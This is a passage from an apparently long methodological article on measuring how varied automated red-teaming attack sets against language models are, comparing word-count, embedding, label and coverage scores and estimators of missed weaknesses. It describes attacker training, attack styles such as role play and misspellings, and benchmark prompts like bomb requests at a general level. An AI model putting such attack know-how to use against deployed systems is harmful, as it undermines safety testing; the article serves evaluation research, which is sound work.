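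An embedding also reflects the subject of a text at least as much as the way an attack works. Beutel and colleagues' attacker kept writing satirical newspaper columns, each about a different victim. The columns' embeddings would probably lie some distance apart even though they all used one tactic. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) similarly argues that training an attacker on embedding distance does not necessarily produce variety in the style of attack or the category of risk.

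### Tests of the scores against people

Finding out how often these problems occur in practice requires comparing the scores with a reference that doesn't depend on wording. For this comparison, Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowdworkers to each write five responses to the same text, as different as possible in content and structure. Each worker then chose one response and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning. This produced 100 sets with varied content and 100 sets with only varied wording for each of three tasks: ending a story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a three-word prompt. The second kind of set is much like an attack set made by rewriting a single attack.

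Tevet and Berant then checked how well each score separated the two kinds of set, using the best possible cut-off. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Score | Story endings | Replies | Prompt completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n, averaged over n = 1 to 5 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Cosine distance between Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Ratings by other crowdworkers | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

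The n-gram scores were close to their maximum for both kinds of set, which left little room for a difference to show. They still did better than guessing, and Tevet and Berant suggest this is because it is almost impossible to vary a text's meaning without also varying its words. A score that counts words is therefore a passable guide to how varied the content is, as long as no person or training process is trying to raise it.

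To remove the help from differences in wording, they selected 3,000 sets from a larger collection so that distinct-n had no correlation with variety of content. All the embedding-based and other neural scores also became less accurate on these sets. On replies, the best of them had a correlation of 0.60 with the true label, compared with 0.70 for human ratings. Some of the embedding scores' earlier success probably came from differences in wording too.

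A second experiment varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses words. On all three tasks, distinct-n followed the temperature more closely than the human ratings did (on prompt completions, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.79). Tevet and Berant take this as a hint that temperature mostly changes the surface of a text. If so, turning up the temperature can raise an attack set's distinct-n with little change in content. Their generators, GPT-2 and MASS, are very old, so the effect may be different in a current attacker model.

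Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested twelve scores on sets of four sentences. All four sentences in a set had to use the same few words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". They made some sets less varied by replacing sentences with paraphrases of others in the set. They filled other sets with nonsense, by asking a model for it or by shuffling the words of good sentences. The table gives average scores, out of 100, for sentences from GPT-4 Turbo.

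| Set of four sentences | Pairs with different content | 1 − self-BLEU | Mean cosine distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate sentences | 6 of 6 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 20.1 |
| One paraphrase | 5 of 6 | 73.4 | 22.0 | 12.4 |
| Two sentences with one paraphrase each | 4 of 6 | 64.2 | 20.0 | 3.1 |
| One sentence with two paraphrases, and one other | 3 of 6 | 63.3 | 17.5 | 9.5 |
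| Four separate sentences with all words shuffled | 6 of 6 | 96.8 | 27.6 | 21.3 |

Paraphrases lower the scores here because they take the place of sentences with different content, but the scores don't fall far enough. In the fourth row, half of the pairs have the same content, so a pairwise average that treated paraphrases as copies would drop to about half its original value. One minus self-BLEU falls only to 80% of its original value, and mean cosine distance to 65%. The nearest-neighbour distance falls much further, to 15%, when every sentence has a paraphrase in the set.

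Shuffling the words gave the highest self-BLEU diversity of any set, while the embedding scores barely changed. To measure how often this leads to a wrong ranking, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the diversity of each set, with instructions not to count nonsense as variety, and checked how often each score ranked pairs of sets the same way. A version of self-BLEU that used n-grams up to length three agreed with GPT-4o 73.5% of the time on the good sentences but only 27.6% of the time on the nonsensical ones, well below the 50% expected by chance. The embedding version of the Vendi score, at order 0.5, agreed 80.2% of the time on the good sentences and 81.1% on the nonsensical ones.

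Not every word-counting score breaks down on bad text. Distinct-4 agreed with GPT-4o on 61.7% of the good pairs and 65.9% of the nonsensical ones, which is mediocre but steady. The advantage of embeddings was also smaller on a dataset of explanations for why a statement is absurd, where self-BLEU and the embedding scores both agreed with GPT-4o about 77% of the time. GPT-4o is itself an imperfect reference. Five trained annotators agreed with it on an average of 80.6% of 70 pairs, all from the good sentences, and agreed only moderately with one another. The team had also told GPT-4o to discount nonsense, so a score that responds to shuffled words was bound to do badly on the nonsensical sets.

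That instruction suits commonsense sentences and would usually suit attack sets too. A garbled attack that no longer contains a harmful request adds nothing to a test but raises most word-counting scores.

### Same method, different words

To tell apart tactics that share a goal, a score must distinguish methods when the subject stays the same. None of those experiments tested this. The closest test comes from mathematics. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 80 pairs of correct solutions, four for each of 20 problems, and had people label whether the two solutions in each pair used the same approach. An algebraic and a geometric solution would count as different approaches, but two arrangements of the same algebra would not. Each pair got two independent labels, which agreed 80% of the time, and the team settled the rest.

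Lee, Kim and colleagues compared these labels with two scores, the Jaccard distance between 2-grams and the cosine distance between embeddings. Both scores wrongly gave some same-approach pairs a high distance and some different-approach pairs a low one. They found two causes, and both resemble the effects of padding and rewording on A.

One is text that nearly every solution to a problem contains, such as the restated conditions and the formatting of the answer. On the median problem, this shared text came to 61% by their measure of word overlap, and both scores were much worse at telling approaches apart on problems with more of it. It brings solutions closer together, as the identical padding did with A and B.

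The other cause is paraphrase. The team had a model rewrite the solutions at two levels without changing the approach. The lighter version changed only local wording or notation, for example by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, and the heavier one also changed the overall presentation. The lighter rewrites alone pushed same-approach pairs farther apart than different-approach pairs, and the heavier ones added little. This comparison makes the scores look slightly worse than it should, because the different-approach pairs were the original solutions, and rewriting those would presumably have moved them apart too. But the same mismatch arises when a reader compares a heavily rewritten attack set with one that was not rewritten.

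For a larger test, they used GPT-5.2 to sort solutions by approach, after checking that it agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. They then built pairs of four-solution sets, in which one set covered exactly one more approach than the other, and counted how often each score ranked the more varied set higher. The five scores they tested did well when the sets covered one and two approaches, but much worse when they covered two and three or three and four. The pattern was the same with other encoders, other values of n, larger sets and harder problems, and when they repeated the judging with Claude Sonnet 5.

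A large fall in the score may well mean that an attacker has collapsed onto one method, but a small rise is poor evidence that it has found another. The results also suggest that embeddings are not always the better choice. In comparisons of single pairs of solutions, cosine distance was the weakest of three measures for all three models that had written the solutions, and simple n-gram distance was the strongest for two of them. In the earlier experiments, the sets with varied content differed in topic, which encoders are good at detecting, but solutions to one problem share a topic, as do attacks with one goal.

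Both scores are calculated only from the text, so shared material will bring two attacks closer together and rewording will push them apart, as with solutions. However, the comparison between a mathematical approach and an attack tactic is only an analogy. Nobody in the study labelled an attack, and Lee, Kim and colleagues limit their conclusions to mathematics. The size of the effects could be quite different for prompts, which are often shorter than worked solutions and have less notation to rearrange. Rewording may also stop an attack from working, whereas a correct solution stays correct in new notation.

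### When the score stays high and the attacks converge

A word-counting score can also fail by not changing when diversity does. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker for 24 iterations under three conditions. In the first, the target also learned to refuse attacks during training, as in the first study. In the second, the target stayed fixed. In the third, the target learned as in the first condition, but the attacker learned at half the speed. At each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 training goals. Tava separately measured the spread of its attacks (the mean cosine distance between attacks for the same goal) on 26 other goals.

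| At iteration 24 | Target also learns | Fixed target | Slower attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, as a share of its starting value | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Training attacks with the most common four-word opening (iterations 21–24) | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |
| Mean length in characters (221 at the start) | 311 | 418 | 367 |

In two of the three conditions, the embedding spread fell by nearly half, and more than four in five attacks began with the same four words. But the Jaccard distance between the 3-grams of attacks for one goal was 0.95 after the first iteration and stayed within about 4% of that throughout. Anyone who reported only that distance would have concluded that the attacks were as varied as before.

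A shared four-word opening contains only two 3-grams. If two 60-word attacks share that opening and no other 3-grams, they have 2 of 114 distinct 3-grams in common, and the distance between them is 0.98. The 3-gram distance was close to its maximum from the start, and one repeated phrase could barely lower it. The repetition was immediately obvious from a count of the most common opening.

Counting near-copies would have given only a partial warning. In Tava's first study, the share of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 rose from 0–5% to 13–21% across the three runs, so most pairs stayed below that cut-off while the overall spread fell by more than a third. Tava points out that paraphrases can use the same template and still fall below such a cut-off.

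The spread also depends on when it is measured. When the target was learning too, the spread rose to 14% above its starting value at iteration 7, then fell below three-quarters of the starting value at iteration 16. With the fixed target, it fell below three-quarters at iteration 10, so the narrowing did not depend on the target learning to block some kinds of attack. The successful attacks were less varied than the full set from the first iteration onwards, with 70% to 93% of its spread.

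Length accounts for part of the fall in spread. Before any training in Tava's first study, the mean cosine distance was between 0.24 and 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and about 0.20 for the longest third. Attacks grew longer during training, so the spread would probably have fallen somewhat even if nothing else had changed. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the final spread in the first study was 0.68 to 0.72 of its starting value instead of 0.61 to 0.63. In the second study, this adjustment removed about half of the fall for the slower attacker but much less for the fixed target.

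These adjustments are rough. The longest band had no upper limit, and by the end most pairs fell into it, so comparisons within it still mixed quite different lengths. For the slower attacker, the 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from 0.70 to 0.96, so most of its narrowing could have come from length.

The second study also has only one run per condition, one judge and one encoder. Two of the conditions were identical until the third iteration, yet their spreads differed by 0.16 after the second iteration, so differences between conditions may be partly due to chance. The intervals cover variation between goals but not between runs. The measurements of openings, wording and length were all exploratory, and no person checked the attacks.

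The fall in spread is also hard to interpret as a loss of tactics, because a shared opening brings embeddings closer together whether or not the attacks work in the same way. The automated tactic labels do suggest that the range of tactics narrowed when the target was learning too, with hypothetical framing growing from 5% of the attacks to around 60%. But in one of the three earlier runs, the mix of tactics became more even while the spread within each tactic fell from 0.208 to 0.130. The attacker in that run was apparently repeating itself within several tactics at once, which neither a count of tactics nor a 3-gram score would show.

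Something similar happens outside red teaming. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) follows language models through successive rounds of training on their own output. At ordinary sampling settings, distinct-2, distinct-3 and self-BLEU all changed by less than 0.024 between the original model and the ninth round, and none moved in a consistent direction across five runs. In the same texts, an entropy measure that depends on the number of different items fell in every run, by 0.81 bits, while one that gives more weight to common items rose in every run, by 0.94 bits. Self-BLEU was stable when the texts were split at line breaks, but it fell in all five runs when they were split into fixed windows of 50 tokens.

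### When rewording is a real test

Wording can still matter, since a target may refuse A but answer C. Some methods also add a string of characters that an optimisation procedure has found to make the target comply. The string looks like gibberish to a person, but the attack depends on it, so it belongs with the tactics.

Tava's second study contains some evidence that phrasing can affect success. Once one opening had become common, attacks that used it succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often than the others. Late in training against the fixed target, the success rates were 60% with the opening and 47% without it. Tava leaves the cause open. The target may be weak against that opening, the judge may be more inclined to mark the replies as harmful, or the attacks that use it may differ in other ways. The attacker had also had more practice with the common pattern. Adding the opening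 to attacks that lack it, and removing it from attacks that have it, would help separate these explanations.

The objection holds when the target's behaviour changes more with the wording than it does when someone sends the same prompt again. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that even unaltered prompts succeed more often when a tester samples more replies to each, so a hundred rewordings of A will probably produce some harmful replies even if the wording makes no difference. If A and C each draw a harmful reply about one time in ten, rewording has had the same effect as resampling. If the target refuses A every time and usually answers C, the wording matters, and further rewordings are worth testing.

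The rewordings also have to keep the goal fixed, or a change in the reply may not be due to the phrasing. Even C is slightly broader than A, so a target might reasonably answer C by suggesting a locksmith but refuse to explain how to pick a lock. The rewordings should be sentences that a real user or attacker might write, unless the tester wants to know how the target handles strange input.

Under those conditions, varied wording supports a claim about how consistently the target responds. This claim is worth making separately for each goal, for example that the target refused 97 of 100 phrasings of the lock question. Varied wording doesn't support a claim about how many different weaknesses the set has probed. A set of 1,000 prompts made up of 100 phrasings for each of 10 goals may score as high on diversity as a set with 1,000 goals, but it covers only 10.

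## Counting harm categories and attack tactics

Telling 1,000 different goals from 10 goals phrased 100 ways each requires working out what each prompt asks for. In a large generated set, a classifier or language model usually does this, labeling each attack from a list of harm categories, a list of tactics, or both. The diversity score depends only on those labels. The two lock-picking questions, A and C, should get the same harm label however different their wording.

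### Shares, entropy and the Gini–Simpson index

The simplest label score is the share of categories hit:

share of categories hit = (categories with at least one successful attack) / (categories on the list)

Suppose an attacker has 100 successes against a list of ten categories, with 91 in fraud and one in each of the others. It has hit 100% of the categories, but so has an attacker with ten successes in each. Two other scores tell these cases apart. If p₁ to p_K are the shares of the successes in the K categories:

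normalised entropy = −(Σ pₖ ln pₖ) / ln K

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Normalised entropy runs from 0, when every success falls in one category, to 1, when all categories have equal shares. In the example, fraud contributes 0.086 to the sum and each of the other nine categories contributes 0.046, for a total of 0.50. Dividing by ln 10 (2.30) gives a normalised entropy of 0.22.

The Gini–Simpson index is the probability that two successes drawn at random belong to different categories, if the first is put back before the second is drawn. Here it is 1 − (0.91² + 9 × 0.01²), or 0.17. Its maximum for K categories is 1 − 1/K, so an even spread over ten categories scores only 0.90.

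| 100 successes over ten categories | Categories hit | Normalised entropy | Gini–Simpson | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in each | 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 10.0 |
| 91 in one, 1 in each of the others | 100% | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1.6 |
| 50 in each of two, none elsewhere | 20% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

The last column is the exponential of the entropy before division by ln K. The Vendi score is calculated the same way from eigenvalues. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) gives the ecologist Lou Jost's argument for this measure: splitting every category into two equal halves should double the diversity, and it doubles the exponential of the entropy but not the entropy itself. By this measure, the 91-and-nine set is about as varied as an even spread over 1.6 categories.

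K has to be the number of categories in the whole list. If a tester instead divides by the logarithm of the number of categories hit, the set in the last row gets a normalised entropy of 1.00, even though it missed eight of the ten categories.

*ASPIRE*, the system for attacking agents, reports both indices because entropy is more sensitive to rare categories, while the Gini–Simpson index mostly reflects the common ones. In the example, the nine single successes supply 83% of the entropy. When four models took turns as the attacker, their normalised entropy for methods stayed between 0.77 and 0.79, but for consequences it ranged from 0.59 with Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite to 0.90 with Gemini-3.7-Flash. The Gini–Simpson index for consequences put the four models in the same order, from 0.48 to 0.74, so it added little in this case.

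Those figures also show why K matters. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the system found 43 consequences. Over 43 categories, a Gini–Simpson index of 0.74 would limit normalised entropy to about 0.67, so the reported 0.90 must have been calculated over fewer categories.

*ASPIRE* counts each combination of consequence, method and point of entry once, however often it succeeds. That suits a developer who wants a list of weaknesses, but it can greatly change the indices. If the 91 fraud successes all repeated one combination, they would count as one, and the normalised entropy would rise from 0.22 to 1.00. The number of combinations is also useful in its own right. When the system only followed up leads from its initial survey of the agent, it succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 combinations. The full system succeeded in 52.4% of its tests and found 96.

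### Grids of harm and tactic

A set of attacks can cover many harms with only a few tactics, so some testers use a grid with a row for each harm category and a column for each tactic. The score is the share of cells that contain an attack. The idea comes from *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which adapted quality-diversity search, a family of methods that look for many different kinds of good solutions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which presents Rainbow Teaming as its own work, claims that Rainbow Teaming was the first to apply such a search to attacks on language models.

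The search keeps the grid as an archive and repeats three steps:

1. Take a prompt from the archive and have a language model rewrite it.
2. Work out which cell the new prompt belongs in.
3. Store it there if the cell is empty or if it is a better attack than the one already there.

*Rainbow Teaming* lists among its limitations that someone has to fix the categories in advance and that the grid, with one prompt per cell, limits the size of the set. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used 10 harm categories and 12 tactics, so each run of 1,000 steps gave 120 prompts, and the process was repeated until there were 800. Those 800 prompts fill at most 120 cells, so each filled cell holds more than six prompts on average.

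*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* uses a grid both to train attackers and to score them. It defines "goal-driven" diversity by two labels, the harm category of the target's reply and the style of the attack. The 14 harm categories come from Llama Guard 3, a classifier for unsafe content. Ten of the 11 attack styles resemble those of *Rainbow Teaming*, and the paper adds "straightforward request". Combining the categories and styles gives 154 cells. A set of only straightforward requests could cover all 14 harm categories and still fill only 9% of the grid.

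Its other main measure, the QD-Score, is the sum of the judge's estimates, from 0 to 1, of how likely the reply in each filled cell is to be unsafe, with a maximum of 154. The table gives results for two of the targets. The approximate averages are the QD-Score divided by the number of filled cells.

| Source of attacks | Llama 3.1 8B: cells filled | QD-Score | Average per filled cell | Gemma 2 9B: cells filled | QD-Score | Average per filled cell |
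|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prompts from two public datasets | 11% | 6.6 | 0.39 | 12% | 2.2 | 0.12 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 0.52 | 66% | 53.2 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning for success | 58% | 64.2 | 0.72 | 58% | 63.9 | 0.72 |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 80.2 | 0.70 | 75% | 77.0 | 0.67 |
| *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | 96% | 102.2 | 0.69 | 98% | 93.9 | 0.62 |

The new method leads because it fills more cells of the grid. Its average attack is no more harmful than that of an attacker trained only to succeed. GFlowNets, an earlier training method that considers only the diversity of embeddings, filled about three-quarters of the grid, so training for diverse embeddings does lead an attacker to some new harms and tactics.

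A weakness of the coverage figure is that a cell counts as filled if it contains any prompt at all. The raw prompts for Gemma filled 12% of the cells with an average score of 0.12, so most of those cells must hold attacks that the judge rated as failures. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* also plots the share of prompts in the archive that exceed each harm score, which is more informative. A tester who reports only one coverage figure should at least state the score an attack needs to fill a cell.

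GPT-4.1 assigned the styles in these results. To check that the method's lead didn't depend on one labelling model, the team had a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the styles. The method's QD-Scores fell by 2% to 10% across three targets, but it stayed ahead on all of them. This supports the ranking, but the check covered only the style labels. Llama Guard 3 supplied the harm categories and harm scores in both training and evaluation.

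### When varied text keeps returning to one topic

Ideally, a check on text scores would use prompts where the wording varies but the harm doesn't, and the reverse. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, built such sets from existing attack data. Some used one template for many harmful topics, while others used many templates for one topic. They then compared the usual text scores with a new measure of topic diversity, which for each attack is:

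topic diversity = 1 − (average cosine similarity to the k nearest attacks)

The formula is a nearest-neighbour score like those used on ordinary embeddings, but the embedding comes from a safety classifier, LLaMA-Guard-3-1B, which takes both the prompt and the reply as input. Because the classifier was trained to recognise kinds of harm, its embeddings should represent the harm and leave out most of the wording. The measure needs no list of categories, so it falls somewhere between a text score and a label.

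| Score | One template, many topics | Many templates, one topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − self-BLEU | 0.01–0.04 | 0.03–0.09 |
| Ordinary embeddings | 0.21–0.27 | 0.26–0.50 |
| Topic diversity, LLaMA-Guard-3-1B | 0.11–0.15 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Topic diversity, DuoGuard | 0.11–0.15 | 0.10–0.17 |
| Topic diversity, Qwen3Guard | 0.12–0.26 | 0.14–0.19 |

Both text scores tend to be higher for the sets with one topic, the opposite of what a measure of harm diversity should show. LLaMA-Guard-3-1B separates the two kinds of set cleanly, but the other two safety classifiers don't, so the result supports using that model much more than using safety classifiers in general.

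Ding and colleagues then compared attack methods on several targets. Here are some of the results for GPT-4o, with diversity measured only on successful attacks. The first four methods and RedTopic train an attacker by reinforcement learning without giving it a list of topics. ASTRAL works from preset strategies and harm categories.

| Method | Success rate | 1 − self-BLEU | Ordinary embeddings | Topic diversity |
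|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues' method | 37.7% | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.021 |
| Hong and colleagues' method | 82.4% | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.010 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 79.9% | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.017 |
| CALM | 82.7% | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.011 |
| RedTopic | 23.6% | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.139 |
| ASTRAL | 6.6% | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.137 |

CALM and RedTopic score almost the same on self-BLEU and fairly close on ordinary embeddings, but RedTopic's topic diversity is 13 times CALM's. In the sample prompts, CALM wrote about assassins and armed gangs whether its starting text was about a phone number or a cup of tea, and the method of Perez and colleagues kept producing stories about hackers. ASTRAL has no measurable variety by self-BLEU but nearly the highest topic diversity.

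The table also fits Ding and colleagues' finding that topic diversity falls as the success rate rises. Part of that fall may occur because a higher success rate produces a larger set of successes, and nearest neighbours tend to be closer in a larger set. But set size is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold gap, especially given the assassins.

RedTopic's lead should also be discounted somewhat, because its training rewarded the same topic score. A better test is how evenly its successful attacks spread across the 12 harm categories published by MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. RedTopic had the most even spread of the methods that start without a topic list, with a 21% gain in entropy, but this gain is far smaller than its lead in topic diversity.

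Ding and colleagues also add up the topic diversity of all successful attacks, divide by the number of attempts, and treat the result as the number of distinct weaknesses found per 100 attempts. On GPT-4o, RedTopic scores 3.23 and ASTRAL 2.06. But the method adds distances rather than counting weaknesses, so a hundred near-copies at a distance of 0.03 from their neighbours contribute the same total as ten attacks at 0.30.

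### How labels mislead

Label counts can be padded too. Four of the 11 styles in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* are slang, technical terms, misspellings and uncommon dialects, which mostly describe wording. "How do I pcik a lokc?" would count as a different tactic from A and fill a new cell. These four styles account for 56 of the 154 cells, so an attacker could fill over a third of the grid by rewriting one plain request for each harm category in all four styles. As with other rewordings, a new cell filled this way records a separate flaw only if the target refuses the plain request.

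A single phrase can also change a label. The instructions for the style-labelling model include two solved examples, one of which labels a question about a crime that happened "last year" as a "historical scenario". A model that follows this example might change the label of almost any direct question once someone adds a date.

The other example asks the target to act as the user's dead grandmother, and the instructions label it as role play. It could just as well be labeled emotional manipulation, but the model has to pick one label. *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) classifies a similar story, about a great-grandmother, as a historical anecdote with psychological pressure.

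That family story is one of four subcategories of requests for instructions for making explosives. The other three are a plain request, a request with a claimed educational purpose, and a request from someone claiming to be a police officer. These are reasonably distinct tactics, but counting each subcategory as a harm would give four harms for one goal.

Broad categories cause the opposite error by making different attacks look alike. Llama Guard 3's "non-violent crimes" include fraud, theft, arson, drug offences, unlicensed firearms and hacking. Lock-picking and cheque forgery (A and B) would both fall into this category if the classifier labelled the replies unsafe. A thousand attacks about forged cheques would count as one category, and so would a thousand spread over every crime in it.

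The share of categories hit is the measure most sensitive to labelling errors. Suppose 1,000 successful attacks all concern fraud, and the classifier puts 5% of them in one of the 13 other categories at random. The 50 errors will probably reach every category, making coverage appear to be 100%. Normalised entropy would be only 0.12 and the Gini–Simpson index 0.10, so both indices would still show that the set is concentrated in one category. Real errors are likely to fall mostly in closely related categories, which would inflate the share less. Replies that the judge wrongly marks as harmful can also fill cells that should be empty.

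A practical safeguard is to read the attacks in cells with only one or two entries, since these attacks are usually few and contribute most to the coverage figure.

### The list sets the denominator

Even with perfect labels, the score depends on how the list is divided into categories. In the table, only the categories differ from the earlier example, which had 91 successes in fraud and nine elsewhere.

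| Change to the list of ten categories | Categories hit | Normalised entropy | Gini–Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Merge the nine small categories into one | 100% | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Split fraud into seven equal types | 100% | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Add ten categories that the attacks never reach | 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Merging categories doubles the normalised entropy because it lowers the maximum possible entropy by more than it lowers the actual entropy. Splitting fraud has the largest effect, and it may be justified if the seven types need different defences. Adding empty categories to the list doesn't change the Gini–Simpson index, so a reader can't use the index to find out what a set has missed.

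The same attacks can cover different shares of two published category lists. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* has separate categories for fraud, hacking, controlled substances and illegal weapons, so attacks on those four would cover 4 of its 10 categories. In Llama Guard 3's list, they could all fall under non-violent crimes, which is 1 of 14 categories. Attacks on privacy, defamation, intellectual property and elections would cover 4 of those 14, but the other list has no obvious place for any of them. *RainbowPlus* (2025) says its list builds on Llama Guard's, but it gives terrorism its own category, while the version of Llama Guard's list in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* includes terrorism among violent crimes.

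Benchmarks also differ in their categories. Ding and colleagues described their results using the 12 MLCommons categories, but chose their topic model using 15 topics from JailbreakV-28K, a 2024 benchmark of attack prompts.

| Subject | MLCommons | JailbreakV-28K topics |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual crimes and content | Three categories | Child abuse only |
| Defamation and intellectual property | One category each | None |
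| Suicide and self-harm | One category | None of its own |
| Professional advice | One category | Two, one of them for health |
| Malware | None of its own | One |
| Animal abuse | None of its own | One |
| Politics and government | None | Two |

A set could cover every JailbreakV-28K topic without including any attacks about defamation. The topics also overlap, since malware and child abuse are both illegal activities and "illegal activity" is itself a topic. Which topic an attack is labelled with therefore depends partly on the labeller's habits.

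The same problem affects agents, where the list may consist of tools instead of harms. The introduction to *ASPIRE* reports coverage of 98.4% of tools and 100% of environments. The 98.4% covers only tools that read information, such as a calendar, and the attacks exploited 60 of those 61. Of the 90 tools that change something, such as those that send money, the attacks exploited 52, or 57.8%. For a developer worried about damage, the lower figure is probably more important.

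*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* acknowledges that a different list of styles could change its absolute scores, and leaves a systematic test for later. Until someone runs one, its coverage of 96% to 98% applies only to those 154 cells.

A tester can also have a language model sort the successful attacks into groups without a fixed list, which may reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to list. But the model creates a group only when it has an attack to put in it, so the share of groups hit is always 100%, and only the number of groups and the evenness of their sizes are informative. Both depend on the instructions. If told to group by crime, the model should separate A and C from B, but if told to group by broad kind of harm, it might put all three together. The number of groups is therefore hard to compare between sets unless the same model sorts both sets at once, without knowing which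 set each attack came from.

### Duplicates and inherited categories

Many generated sets start from a fixed benchmark, which may be less varied than its size suggests. AdvBench, for example, is a widely used list of 520 harmful instructions. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) finds that 24 of them (4.6%) mention a bomb and describes these as slight variations of one request. Several differ only in whether they ask for a guide, a tutorial or a set of instructions. If a target model learns to refuse that one request, the measured attack success rate could fall by up to 4.6 percentage points.

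*Intent Laundering* (2026) compared all the prompts with one another and found that more than 45% were near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95. Even at 0.99, which should match only almost exact copies, fewer than 90% of the prompts were unique. Most matches at these thresholds are probably the same kind of repetition as in the bomb prompts. An attack method that rewrites all 520 instructions covers far fewer than 520 distinct goals.

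Some practitioners have noticed this problem. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners, 12 who had created their own datasets and 10 who had reused existing ones. One who had reused AdvBench complained that many prompts differed only superficially. Another practitioner said that BeaverTails, a dataset with more than 100 labelled harmful actions, mostly contained the same actions in different words.

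Practitioners who reused data generally didn't plan its diversity themselves. They kept the categories of the original dataset, or of the classifier they used to filter it, and seldom questioned them. One practitioner considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy of risks. This check measures the share of the taxonomy's categories that the dataset covers, but it doesn't show whether the taxonomy was complete.

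Participants also used personal judgement to decide what to keep. One favoured illegal activities over fake news about celebrities because illegal activities seemed more serious. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. Both decisions may have been sensible, but they changed what a full score would mean, and a reader who saw only the benchmark's name wouldn't know.

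The interviews reflect academic practice more than that of large developers, because 15 of the 22 participants were PhD students and only three worked in industry. None had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming, although one pointed out that judging a recipe for poison gas takes a specialist.

Of two participants who collected attacks from real users, one drew up 22 categories before testing began, and the other sorted the conversations afterwards into six types of risk. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues see a trade-off, because a list made in advance can miss harms that nobody expected, while one made afterwards depends more on the person sorting. A third practitioner, who ran public attack competitions, told them "you can never say" that a set of attacks is representative, because new attacks keep appearing.

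## Estimating what a test set has missed

A diversity score depends only on the attacks in the set, so it can't show what the set has missed. Suppose the same 200 successful attacks expose 30 weaknesses in each of two targets. One target has 30 weaknesses in all and the other has 300. The diversity score is the same for both, but the tester has found every weakness in the first target and only a tenth of those in the second.

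Counting harm categories helps only with harms that someone has listed. To estimate what else is missing, a tester needs either an assumption about how the attacker generates attacks or a record of which parts of the target the attacks have exercised.

### Singletons and doubletons

Ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest have methods for estimating how many species they failed to catch. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, a kind of software testing in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and checks whether any of them crashes the software. Each input corresponds to an insect, and each path through the code to a species. For an attack set, the insects would be successful attacks, and the species would be clusters of attacks that share a goal and a tactic.

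The main hypothesis in *STADS* is that the rare species in a sample contain almost all the information about the missing ones. Common species would turn up in nearly any sample, so finding them reveals little about what remains. The estimates therefore use four counts:

- n, the number of successful attacks
- S, the number of clusters they fall into
- f₁, the number of singletons, which are clusters with exactly one attack
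- f₂, the number of doubletons, which are clusters with exactly two

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, gives the probability that the attacker's next success will belong to a new cluster:

unseen share = f₁ / n

This works because removing an attack from the set leaves its cluster unrepresented only if the attack was a singleton. If we remove each of the n attacks in turn, putting it back before removing the next, this happens f₁ times.

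The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives the total number of clusters, including those the attacker has yet to find:

estimated total = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose that all the rare clusters are equally likely and that a sample of this size contains an average of λ attacks from each. If the attacks arrive at random, the numbers of rare clusters with zero, one and two attacks should be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number of missing clusters can therefore be estimated as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of clusters with exactly one and two attacks. This estimate tends to be too low if some rare clusters are much rarer than others, so Chao1 is best read as a lower bound. When no cluster has exactly two attacks, f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 replaces the fraction.

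Suppose an attacker has produced 200 successful attacks in 30 clusters, including 12 singletons and 6 doubletons. The unseen share is 12/200, or 6%, so about one new success in 17 should fall in a new cluster. The estimated total is 30 + 144/12 = 42 clusters, and the set contains about 71% of them. These two results are compatible because the 12 missing clusters are rare and together should account for only 6% of the attacker's successes.

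The unseen share can also be calculated per attempt. If the attacker needed 2,000 attempts to get its 200 successes, the chance that its next attempt reveals a new cluster is 12/2,000, or 0.6%.

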